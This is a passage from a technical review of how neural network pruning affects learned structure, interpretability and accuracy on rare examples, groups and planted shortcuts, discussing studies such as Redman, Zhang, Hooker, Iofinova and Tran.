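To test whether pruning needs this information, they made a Gaussian copy of ImageNet32 by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class and colour channel and sampling as many images as the original dataset contains. The copy was designed to keep the averages and pairwise correlations, but it has no sharp edges. They trained a network with two hidden layers on each dataset and pruned it to 97.2% sparsity over ten rounds. The masks from real photographs were local, while those from the copy were diffuse and had no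 obvious structure.

The best-supported part of their account is that local masks in this network require non-Gaussian statistics, since pairwise correlations alone do not produce them. Locality could still have disappeared for other reasons. Fitting each colour channel separately may have also removed correlations between channels. Redman and colleagues used the copy to study masks, not accuracy. If the network learned the copy poorly, that could also explain the loss of locality, as Pellegrini and Biroli's experiment with arbitrary labels suggests.

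The rest of the account concerns how pruning uses the non-Gaussian information. Redman and colleagues measured the kurtosis of λ, the weighted sum that a unit computes from its inputs before applying its activation function:

kurt(λ) = E[(λ − λ̄)⁴] / (E[(λ − λ̄)²])²,

where E is the average over images and λ̄ is the average of λ. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A signal that is 0 for 90% of images, and +1 or −1 equally often for the rest, has a kurtosis of 0.1/0.1², or 10. An edge detector behaves somewhat like this, with a weak response to most images and a strong one to a few.

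A comparison of iterative, one-shot and random pruning at the same sparsities found that random pruning did not raise kurtosis, so losing connections can't by itself explain the rise. One-shot magnitude pruning raised kurtosis and produced more local masks than random pruning did. Iterative pruning raised kurtosis further, and it surpassed one-shot pruning in kurtosis at a lower sparsity than in locality. This order fits the proposed feedback loop, in which less Gaussian signals and more local masks reinforce each other.

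Redman and colleagues then removed one weight at a time and calculated the relative change in the unit's kurtosis. A positive change means that removing the weight makes the unit's signal less Gaussian. For example, suppose a unit adds the edge-like signal above to independent Gaussian noise with the same variance, which gives a kurtosis of 4.75. Removing the weight on the noise raises the kurtosis to 10, a relative change of (10 − 4.75)/4.75, or about +1.1. If the weight on the edge signal is removed instead, the kurtosis falls to 3, a relative change of about −0.4.

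In the real network, the weights that iterative pruning was about to remove had positive scores on average, while those it would remove in later rounds had negative scores on average. For example, the average score of the weights removed in the eighth round was negative until the seventh round ended, then became positive.

From this, Redman and colleagues hypothesize that iterative magnitude pruning increases kurtosis as much as possible. Their evidence does not establish this, because single-weight scores don't determine the effect of removing many weights together. A first round at 30% removes about 940,000 weights from the first layer at once, and removing one weight changes the scores of the others on the same unit. A proof would require comparing every possible choice of weights, which they acknowledge is infeasible. A more practical test would be to prune by kurtosis score and see whether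 local patches appear, but they leave such a pruning method to future work. They also cite a theoretical study by Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, which argues that locality requires inputs with a kurtosis below 3, whereas the units in Redman and colleagues' network were above 3. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns a network's inputs and the other its internal signals, but nobody has yet reconciled them.

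Whatever the exact mechanism, the pruning method affects how local the masks are. According to Redman and colleagues, Pellegrini and Biroli found that SNIP and SynFlow produced masks that were less local. Both methods compute their scores from untrained weights, so they have no learned features to build on.

### More modular weights without simpler decisions

Structure in the weights might also make a network's decisions simpler, for instance if separate groups of neurons handled separate classes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Siyu Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies images by splitting them into patches and using attention to combine information from the patches. Most of the experiments used Wanda, which prunes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Zhang then fine-tuned the pruned models for two epochs and, as a control,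 fine-tuned the dense model in the same way without pruning it.

Zhang measured modularity by treating each of the model's fully connected blocks as a graph, with neurons as points and absolute weights as the strengths of the links between them. An algorithm divided each graph into 12 groups. The "cut" is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's link strength that leads outside the group. The modularity gap is the average cut of copies with shuffled weights minus the cut of the real graph, so a larger gap means that the real graph separates into groups more cleanly relative to chance.

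A class circuit is a small set of nodes (neurons and other internal signals) that can reproduce the model's decision about one class when every other node is fixed at its average value. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes from 74,160 possible nodes. Because a circuit can be smaller just by being less accurate, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they all matched their own models equally well, as measured by kappa.

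| | Dense | Dense, fine-tuned | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average class circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Same top answer as the dense model | 100% | 90.0% | 87.8% | 65.1% |
| Accuracy kept when 10% of nodes are fixed at random | 76% | 74% | 50% | 2% |

Pruning to 70% doubled the modularity gap, but the class circuits became slightly larger. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning alone enlarged them by 0.24 percentage points and pruning by another 0.58. Pruning also did not separate the classes, since the nodes that appeared in at least 90% of a model's class circuits made up a slightly larger share of the average circuit after pruning. The pruned circuits contained about a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights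 throughout the network.

Much of the extra modularity came from the positions of the missing weights. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights but left the missing ones in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54. The wiring had become easier to divide into groups, but the model still used nodes throughout those groups to recognize a class.

However, the measured circuit sizes depend on the method. Removing nodes makes the model's normalization layers amplify the remaining ones, which can make pruned circuits look smaller than dense ones if it isn't corrected. In a test on 20 classes with a different way of replacing the removed nodes, circuits at 70% sparsity were still larger than dense ones, but those at 90% were not clearly different. None of the alternative methods showed a clear reduction in circuit size. The study covers only two related vision transformers, and its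 intervals reflect the choice of classes, not variation between training runs.

A restoration experiment provides better evidence that the model uses these circuits. Zhang pruned the model to 70% in one shot, without fine-tuning, then restored some of the removed weights. Restoring weights inside a class's own dense circuit reversed 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, reversed at most 42%. For American alligators, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in their circuit brought it back to 92%. Unlike the modularity of the weights, the dense circuit therefore shows which connections a class depends on.

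Pellegrini and Biroli's network may have developed useful structure because it was retrained after every pruning round, so each new mask reflected weights that had adapted to the previous one. Zhang's models received only brief fine-tuning. The architectures and measurements also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retraining.

### Reusable parts in networks that draw pictures

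Some pruning methods may leave more organized computation than others. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs a colour. The target pictures are a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The networks that produced the images on Picbreeder tend to have reusable parts, such as a neuron that makes a picture symmetrical. Networks trained by gradient descent can draw nearly the same pictures, but their internal computation is usually tangled.

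Do and colleagues kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomized its trainable weights again and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the symmetrical features came back, although this depended heavily on the training settings. The wiring made one kind of solution easier to reach without supplying its weights, which is directly relevant to the retraining question. However, that wiring came from evolution rather than pruning.

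They then developed a pruning method that compares the patterns that neurons in the same layer produce across the picture, removes one neuron from any pair whose patterns are too similar, fine-tunes the rest and repeats. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

A numerical score was computed by changing each remaining weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Lottery-ticket pruning, Wanda and LLM-Pruner (a structured method for language models) scored zero with the same number of parameters, while pruning by similarity scored above zero for all three pictures. The score also fell when the network had fewer or more layers than the best number for its picture.

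The score is a rough measure of reusable parts. A weight that does almost nothing would pass the test, and a network that drew the object badly would score zero even if it were well organized. The results are more convincing as a comparison between pruning methods than as a measure of compositionality.

Do and colleagues also argue that compositional solutions become rarer in wider networks. For a target made of *P* parts and a network with width *W* and depth *L*, they bound the share of well-fitting solutions that are compositional by

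*W*! / ((*W* − *P*)! · *W*^(*P*(*L* − 1))).

With two parts and three layers, the bound falls from 0.9% at a width of 10 to about 0.01% at a width of 100. But with two layers, it rises from 90% to 99%, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the share approaches zero at any fixed depth of two or more.

The experiments indicate that two pruned networks of the same size can be organized very differently. Each of these networks learns only one picture, so the experiments do not test whether reusable parts help with unfamiliar inputs.

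### Saliency maps of sparse networks

A saliency map shows how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) compared such maps for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They pruned up to 70% of the weights by magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy fell only from 84.15% for the dense network to 83.99% at 70% sparsity.

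Two methods produced the saliency maps. Vanilla Gradients calculates how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, and Integrated Gradients averages this sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the real one. According to the paper's main results, the maps concentrated on fewer pixels after light pruning, and the improvement levelled off at about 10% sparsity for Vanilla Gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients. The abstract reports that heavy pruning makes the maps less concentrated, but the main results describe a plateau.

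Suwal and colleagues also removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy fell. A faster fall is supposed to show that the map found the pixels the network relied on. By this test, Vanilla Gradients was most faithful at 20% sparsity and Integrated Gradients at 50% to 70%.

Zhang's results give a reason to doubt this interpretation. Pruned vision transformers lost confidence faster than dense ones even when Zhang removed pixels in random order. Zhang therefore measured how much more damage removing pixels in the map's order did than removing them in random order. The difference was 0.18 for the dense model, 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. Suwal and colleagues did not report results for a random order or compare several dense networks with different seeds, so a similar fragility could explain some of the apparent improvement in the ResNet-18 maps.

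The researchers also extracted visual concepts, recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, for the parachute class. In the dense network, the main concepts were brightly coloured canopies against clear sky. From 30% sparsity onward, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water or unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. If these concepts reflect what the network uses, the features it relies on changed while its accuracy hardly did. But the researchers judged the concepts by eye and for only one class, so this is weak evidence of a general shift.

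### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Networks that are sparse during training seem to develop simpler computation than networks pruned afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Disabling a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the nodes were necessary for the task.

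The 16-fold figure isn't directly comparable with Zhang's main result, because it counts connections rather than nodes, and a count of connections favours a model that already has few of them. Still, the circuits in the sparse language models were often simple enough for a person to follow in full, with neurons that corresponded to recognizable concepts. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparse connections, while later pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

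*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that holds for one kind of input may not hold for another.

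Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but questioned whether the circuits match the models' computation. According to Zhang, a circuit found by this kind of search can follow rules that the full model doesn't use, and can generalize differently from it. A readable circuit could therefore give the right answer on the inputs used to find it and still mispredict what the model does on other inputs.

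In a post announcing the work, Gao describes the models as extremely expensive to train and run, and considers it unlikely that anyone will pretrain frontier models this way. Making the weights sparser also reduces the models' capability. Because the models have no dense parent, studying them can't show what pruning preserves.

### From structure to behaviour on new inputs

A network must ignore colour if its mask removes every path from the colour inputs, but pruning rarely removes every path from a set of inputs. In Pellegrini and Biroli's network with 1% of its weights left, each input value still connects to about ten first-layer units on average, so predictions can depend on almost any part of the picture.

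Where paths remain, behaviour depends on the values of the weights, which the mask doesn't show. For example, two block classifiers could have the same mask, but one has weights of 1 for colour and 0.2 for shape, and the other has the reverse. Both classify blue cubes and red spheres correctly, but they disagree about a blue sphere.

Zhang's figures also show that structure and predictions can be only loosely related. Pruning to 70% doubled the modularity gap, yet the pruned model disagreed with the dense one on 12.2% of ordinary validation images, compared with 10.0% for the dense model that was only fine-tuned. The restoration experiment links structure to behaviour more directly because it changes particular weights and measures the effect, but it too used ordinary ImageNet images.

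Inspection can still suggest which new inputs to test. If heavily pruned networks rely more on water and background textures to recognize parachutes, they should lose more accuracy than the dense networks they were pruned from when parachutes are photographed against unfamiliar backgrounds. Suwal and colleagues did not run that comparison.

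## Comparisons of predictions on rare examples and groups

Comparing the predictions of sparse and dense networks on thousands of images shows which images they differ on, even if nobody knows in advance what those images have in common. Researchers have used this method mainly to test whether most of the harm from pruning falls on rare examples and small groups of people.

### Images on which dense and sparse populations disagree

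For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Sara Hooker and others trained 30 dense image classifiers and 30 more at each of several sparsities, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each network started from its own random weights, and the sparse ones lost their smallest weights gradually during training. No sparse network was pruned from an already trained dense one, so the study compares what dense training and sparse training usually produce.

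The researchers called a test image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common answer among the 30 dense networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 sparse ones. For example, if 25 dense networks classify a picture as a canoe and 18 sparse networks classify it as a paddle, the picture is a PIE, whichever answer is right. Comparing one dense network with one sparse network would also pick up many images whose answers vary from seed to seed. The most common answer among 30 networks is much more stable.

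They also tested whether pruning affected some classes more than others. For each network, they subtracted its overall accuracy from its accuracy on a class, then compared the dense and sparse values with a t-test. A class that lost as much accuracy as the average therefore did not count as affected. The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 were:

| Networks | Average accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
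|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparse | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparse | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparse | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparse | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Unpruned, weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Some of the affected classes did better than average after pruning, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

The last row shows roughly how much of this is noise. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly changes a network, yet it produced more PIEs than 30% pruning did, probably because networks are almost evenly split on some images. If each network is equally likely to answer "canoe" or "paddle", two populations of 30 will have different majorities about half the time. The t-test has a similar problem. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected even if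 pruning had no effect. By both measures, 30% pruning had little detectable effect. Pruning to 90% clearly had an effect, although perhaps 2,000 of its 5,136 PIEs would have appeared without pruning.

### What the images have in common

PIEs are hard for dense networks too. Their accuracy was 39.81% on the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.75% on the whole ImageNet test set. Part of this gap follows from the definition of PIEs, because pruning changes the majority prediction most easily when the dense networks already disagree. The dense networks' accuracy was only 26.21% on the PIEs identified at 30% sparsity. Light pruning seems to change predictions mainly on very difficult images, while heavy pruning also changes them on easier ones.

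To find out what makes these images difficult, the researchers asked 85 volunteers to label 1,230 ImageNet images, without telling them which were PIEs.

| Property | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Requires distinguishing very similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
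| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise degraded | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Sparse and dense networks differ most on ambiguous images rather than rare ones. When a photograph contains both a canoe and a paddle, a sparse network that switches from one answer to the other is not necessarily worse, and if the label is wrong, the switch may be an improvement. Consistent switches towards one kind of answer, such as the larger object, would still be evidence of a shifted preference, but the study did not report whether they occurred.

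The published figures for CelebA are harder to interpret. The study reports that 16.17% of the test images were PIEs at 90% sparsity, and that accuracy on these images was 50.41%. Errors on the PIEs alone would then make up 8% of the test set, but the total error was about 6%.

### Blond men and other small groups

Most of the evidence about rare groups comes from a follow-up on CelebA, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 to decide whether a celebrity was blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. (The dataset records only whether a person is male, so "women" here means everyone else.) At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%.

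The researchers emphasize false positives, people whom the network wrongly classifies as blond. The false positive rate was 49.54% higher for men and 6.32% higher for women in the pruned networks than in the dense ones. The researchers link this difference to the scarcity of blond men. But only people who are not blond can be false positives, and the dataset contains many men without blond hair. The absolute increases were also small, from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women.

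For blond people themselves, the relevant measure is the false negative rate, or how many of them the networks missed:

| | Blond men | Blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by dense networks | 62.65% | 19.09% |
| Missed by 95% sparse networks | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| Increase in percentage points | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Share of the dense networks' correct answers lost | 14% | 10% |

Pruning raised the error rate by more percentage points for blond women than for blond men, but it eliminated a larger share of the correct predictions for blond men. The dense networks already misclassified most blond men, so they had fewer correct predictions to lose. Whether pruning hurt blond men, the rarest group, the most therefore depends on the measure.

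Hooker and colleagues also introduced a better way to find affected images. For each possible label, they take the absolute difference between the number of dense and sparse networks that predict it, then add up these differences. If 16 of 30 dense networks and 14 of 30 sparse ones predict "blond", the majority changes but the score is only 4. If 29 dense networks and 16 sparse ones predict "blond", the majority stays the same but the score is 26. Images whose majority changes only because both votes were nearly tied therefore rank low. Rare attributes were overrepresented among the images with high scores.

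Rare classes often have low accuracy before pruning, which could explain why they do badly afterwards. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) addresses this with a regression that controls for sparsity and for each class's accuracy in the unpruned network. With these controls, rare classes and visually complex classes still had lower accuracy after pruning.

### Gradients and curvature as possible causes

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation for these unequal losses. Let *R*(*a*) be the increase in the average loss of group *a* when an engineer prunes a trained network, and let *d* be the distance between the original and pruned weights. They prove that

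*R*(*a*) ≤ ‖*g*ₐ‖·*d* + ½·λₐ·*d*² + terms of order *d*³.

Here *g*ₐ is the gradient of the group's loss, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, and λₐ is the largest curvature of that loss.

At the end of training, the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset is close to zero, but the gradients for individual groups need not be. Suppose there are 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, with average gradients *g*_A and *g*_B. Their contributions cancel when 90·*g*_A = −10·*g*_B, so the smaller group's average gradient is nine times as large. Suppose also that pruning moves the weights a distance of 0.5, and that groups A and B have gradients of size 0.1 and 0.9 and curvatures of 0.4 and 2. The first- and second-order terms of the Taylor expansion then allow the loss to increase by up to 0.10 for group A and 0.70 for group B.

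The curvature depends partly on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary. For a yes-or-no classifier that outputs a probability *f*, Tran and colleagues' bound on the curvature contains the factor *f*(1 − *f*). This factor is 0.25 when *f* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *f* is 0.01 or 0.99. Small changes to the weights can therefore have a larger effect on groups whose predicted probabilities are close to 0.5.

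The theorem gives only an upper limit on how much pruning can increase a group's loss. Pruning might even move the weights in a direction that reduces the smaller group's loss. At high sparsity, the weights may move too far for the approximation to hold. The bound also applies only to the network immediately after pruning, before any retraining. The link between small groups and large gradients holds exactly only for two groups, because with three or more the gradients can cancel in other ways.

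Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, and removed increasing numbers of weights. As expected, accuracy held steady or rose for White people, who made up 42% of the data, but fell sharply for the smallest group, labelled "Others", which made up 7%. The smaller groups also had larger gradients, higher curvature and lower accuracy before pruning. Because these properties occurred together, the experiment cannot show which one caused the losses.

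Tran and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by penalizing differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. In one test, they trained a small convolutional network to classify ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups. At 90% sparsity, applying the penalty after pruning reduced the gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 percentage points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. Without the penalty, the gap was larger at 30% sparsity (17.9 points) than at 90%, so heavier pruning does not always increase inequality between groups.

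### Sparse networks with little added bias

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found much less damage on CelebA than Hooker and colleagues had. They trained ResNet-18 to predict all 40 of the dataset's attributes, gradually pruning the smallest weights, with five seeds per setting. Accuracy was 90.4% for the dense networks, 91.0% at 90% sparsity and 91.1% at 99.5%. Hooker and colleagues had trained for 10,000 steps, roughly 16 passes through the data, and their pruning is described by other researchers as uniform across layers. Iofinova and colleagues trained for 100 passes and ranked weights across the whole network, and they credit both changes for the better results.

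Their main measure, bias amplification, is the extent to which a network exaggerates a correlation in the data. If 80% of the people with double chins in the test set are men, but 85% of the people the network labels as having double chins are men, bias amplification is 0.05. This is narrower than inductive bias, although a preference for using gender as a clue could produce it. For double chins, the dense networks' bias amplification was 0.053. On average, amplification rose only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity, then more steeply.

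Other properties changed too, as these averages over the attributes show:

| Measure | Dense | 99.5% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the rarer answer, divided by its true frequency | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Difference between confidence and accuracy | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Predictability of one attribute from the network's other answers (*R*²) | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The share of uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, roughly doubled. This made the networks' confidence more accurate, because the dense networks had been overconfident. The last row measures how closely the network's predictions depend on each other. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that sparse networks have fewer distinct features to use, so their predictions for different attributes become more interdependent.

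The effect of pruning also depended on the training task. Dense networks trained on a single attribute amplified bias more than dense networks trained on all 40. For "oval face", bias amplification with respect to gender was 0.15 with single-attribute training and 0.04 with training on all 40. Pruning hardly changed the single-attribute values, but at the highest sparsities, networks trained on all the attributes amplified bias about as much as dense networks trained on one. One interpretation is that learning many attributes encourages a richer set of features, and that extreme pruning removes this advantage.

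The dense networks also indicated where problems would appear after pruning. At the highest sparsities, their bias amplification explained about 73% of the variation between attributes in the sparse networks. Images whose majority answer changed after pruning were much more likely to have had uncertain predictions from the dense networks. An engineer can therefore use a dense network's uncertainty to rank images by how likely their answers are to change, without training a population of sparse networks. As with PIEs, some of this association is expected, since uncertain answers are the easiest to change.

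To test the ranking, Iofinova and colleagues replaced the sparse network's predictions on the most uncertain images with the correct labels. At 99.5% sparsity, replacing 5% of the predictions reduced average bias amplification by 23%, and replacing 10% reduced it by 35%. Using the dense network's predictions instead of the correct labels also helped substantially. The researchers found similar patterns with other architectures and when they pruned a fully trained dense network, where the sparse network does inherit the dense network's weights.

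### Rare diseases in medical images

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on data with extreme differences in class size. Their chest X-ray dataset has 44,625 training images labelled "no finding" but only 88 of pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest), a ratio of 507 to 1. In their skin lesion dataset, the ratio is about 54 to 1. They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both convolutional networks, and pruned them with magnitude pruning, SNIP, GraSP and random pruning at sparsities from 0% to 95% in steps of five points. With three seeds each, this gave 960 configurations.

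With all four methods, rare conditions generally lost 20% of their average precision at lower sparsities than common conditions, and had lost more than common ones by 95% sparsity. Average precision measures how well a network ranks images with a condition above those without it. Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks develop redundant features for common diseases but recognize rare ones using a few connections that pruning can easily remove.

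The measure probably exaggerates this trend. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the condition's share of the images. In the X-ray test set, this share is 0.38 for "no finding" (8,015 of 21,081 images) and 0.003 for calcification of the aorta (55 images). Suppose a dense network scores 0.60 on the first and 0.10 on the second. If pruning reduced the network to random ranking, these scores would fall by 37% and 97%. A 20% fall would mean losing more than half of the network's advantage over chance on "no finding", but only about a fifth on the rare condition. It would be fairer to measure losses relative to that advantage.

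In Khalid and colleagues' comparison, SNIP preserved performance best overall. Magnitude pruning did well at low and moderate sparsity but collapsed at high sparsity, and random pruning failed at lower sparsity. However, they chose the SNIP and GraSP masks on a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained the sparse networks on the medical images, whereas they applied magnitude and random pruning after medical training and did not retrain. They acknowledge that SNIP's advantage could therefore come from training after pruning rather than from its choice of weights.

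They also produced heat maps of the image regions that supported each diagnosis. The agreement between dense and pruned heat maps depended mainly on the pruning method and, unlike average precision, did not consistently depend on how common the disease was. In ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, 29.2% of the gradients used to make the maps were close to zero before pruning, compared with 30.0% after 95% pruning with SNIP and 100% after magnitude pruning. The magnitude-pruned network still had plenty of internal activity, but small changes in that activity hardly affected its diagnosis.

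### Similar accuracy with different mistakes

The pruning method can also change which mistakes a network makes, even when it hardly changes accuracy. Paganini and Forde pruned LeNet in eight ways, starting each time from the same initial weights, and then averaged the networks' predictions.

After 16 rounds, a network with pruning only in its fully connected layers reached 93.3%. A hybrid method, which removed whole channels from convolutional layers and single weights from the others, reached 92.5%, and ordinary magnitude pruning reached 69.5%. Averaging the three networks' predictions gave 94.7%, so the networks made at least some different mistakes. After ten rounds, the three methods had reached 97.3%, 96.9% and 96.5%, and averaging their predictions also gave 97.3%. The average never beat the best single method by more than 0.2 points in the first twelve rounds, so the benefit became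 substantial only after heavy pruning. The methods also left different numbers of weights, and the experiment had no baseline of networks pruned by one method with different seeds.

If different pruning methods cause different mistakes, a list of images affected by one method may be of limited use for another. Such differences would also be evidence that the number of weights removed doesn't explain every mistake, because networks with similar sparsity and accuracy could have different inductive biases.

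### Capacity, preference or too little training

A sparse network could do worse on rare cases for at least three reasons. It may no longer have the capacity to represent them, it may have a stronger preference for common patterns, or it may not have trained enough after pruning. Different controls can help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
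| Less capacity | Train the sparse network longer, with extra weight on rare cases, and compare it with a small dense network of the same size | Rare cases recover only at the expense of common ones, and the small dense network has the same problem |
| Stronger preference for common patterns | Keep the weights fixed and adjust the decision thresholds, or retrain the same mask on balanced data | Rare cases recover with little loss elsewhere |
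| Too little training | Train the sparse and dense networks for the same additional time, without changing the data | The sparse network catches up on rare cases |

Iofinova and colleagues carried out the threshold test. A yes-or-no classifier normally predicts "yes" when its output exceeds 0.5. They chose a new threshold for each attribute so that the network predicted "yes" about as often as "yes" occurred in the validation data, without using information about gender or age. This almost eliminated bias amplification up to 90% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the networks also ranked images slightly better than the dense networks did, on a measure that does not depend on the threshold. These networks therefore still had the information needed to classify the images, and at least part of the bias amplification came from predicting the more common answer too often. The dense networks did this too,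 but pruning increased it. At 99.5% sparsity the ranking was slightly worse than in the dense networks, so pruning may also have removed some information.

Insufficient retraining probably explains some of the damage in the earlier CelebA experiments, but Iofinova and colleagues changed the pruning method as well as the training time. In the medical study, the trend appeared even in the SNIP and GraSP networks, which trained for up to 60 passes after pruning, so insufficient retraining can't be the whole explanation there unless the effect of class size on average precision accounts for the rest.

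The capacity explanation fits the finding in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruning affected at most two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, an easier task than ImageNet. But where weights are removed matters as well as how many. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) attributes most of the unequal damage in small network-attack detectors to pruning each layer separately, and a smaller part to the loss of capacity. Removing the same fraction of weights from every layer can leave a small first layer with too few connections to its inputs. The standard implementation for large image networks leaves the first layer dense, so this problem would not explain their losses.

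*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that common knowledge degrades proportionally more than rare knowledge in compressed language models. So even if capacity were the cause, rare knowledge would not necessarily degrade most.

Rare classes may also be harder for reasons unrelated to their frequency. A hernia might be difficult to see on an X-ray however many examples the network has learned from. Regression can adjust for measured differences in difficulty, but an experiment could separate rarity from difficulty more convincingly. An experimenter could take a balanced dataset, discard most of the training images from randomly chosen classes, train populations of dense and sparse networks on the remaining images, and then repeat this with different classes. If pruning mainly harms whichever classes were made rare, their frequency is the cause, whereas if it harms the same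 classes each time, the cause is something else about their images.

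## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Photographs contain many possible shortcuts, and nobody knows all of them, so an experimenter can plant a known one to test whether a network relies on it. For example, she can give each digit a particular colour in the training images, then break the link between colour and digit in the test images to see which feature the network uses.

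### Coloured digits

The best-known version is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The task has two labels, and every digit is either red or green. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that identifies every digit correctly is still right only about 75% of the time. Colour predicts the training labels better than that. The test images reverse the link between colour and label, so a network that relies on colour does worse than guessing. A greyscale model, which cannot use colour, scored 73.0% on the test images.

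The pruning experiments mostly use ten digits, ten colours and correct labels. In BiasedMNIST, each digit is paired with a background colour, and a proportion ρ of the training images follow this pairing. Researchers call these images bias-aligned and the rest bias-conflicting. ("Bias" here means the correlation in the data, not the network's inductive bias.) In the test set, colour and digit are unrelated. With ρ = 0.99, a rule that uses only colour and a rule that uses only the digit's shape are both at least 99% accurate on the training images, but on the test images the colour rule scores 10% and the shape rule close to 100%.

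A pruned network may score badly on the test images because it relies on colour or because pruning has damaged it more generally. Its accuracy on aligned images helps distinguish the two causes, since that accuracy stays high if the network relies on colour but drops if the damage is general.

### The functional lottery ticket hypothesis

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, first asked whether a network that relies on colour contains a part that recognises digits. They trained networks on two sets of coloured digits. In one set, every digit had its usual colour, while in the other, 90% did and the rest had random colours. If the sets are equal in size, about 5% of the training images have a random colour. All the test images had random colours.

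They trained a dense network on these images in the usual way, froze its weights and learned a mask by gradient descent. Each weight has a trainable number π, and the mask keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−π)). Each step of mask training samples a mask, runs the masked network and adjusts the values of π to reduce the classification loss plus a penalty for keeping weights. The final mask keeps the weights whose π is positive.

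To find a part of the network that reads digits, researchers learned the mask from labelled images with random colours, which removed the shortcut, and tested it on other images of the same kind. The resulting subnetwork recognized digits better than the whole network did. This is evidence about extrapolation with fixed weights. But the mask had one switch for every weight, and the search used the labels to set them, so it might have partly built a digit reader instead of finding one. Running the same search on an untrained network would test this.

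The researchers then turned to retraining and proposed the functional lottery ticket hypothesis: a randomly initialized dense network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone for as many steps as the dense network, does better than it on data from a different distribution than the training data. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets only had to match the dense network on data from the training distribution.

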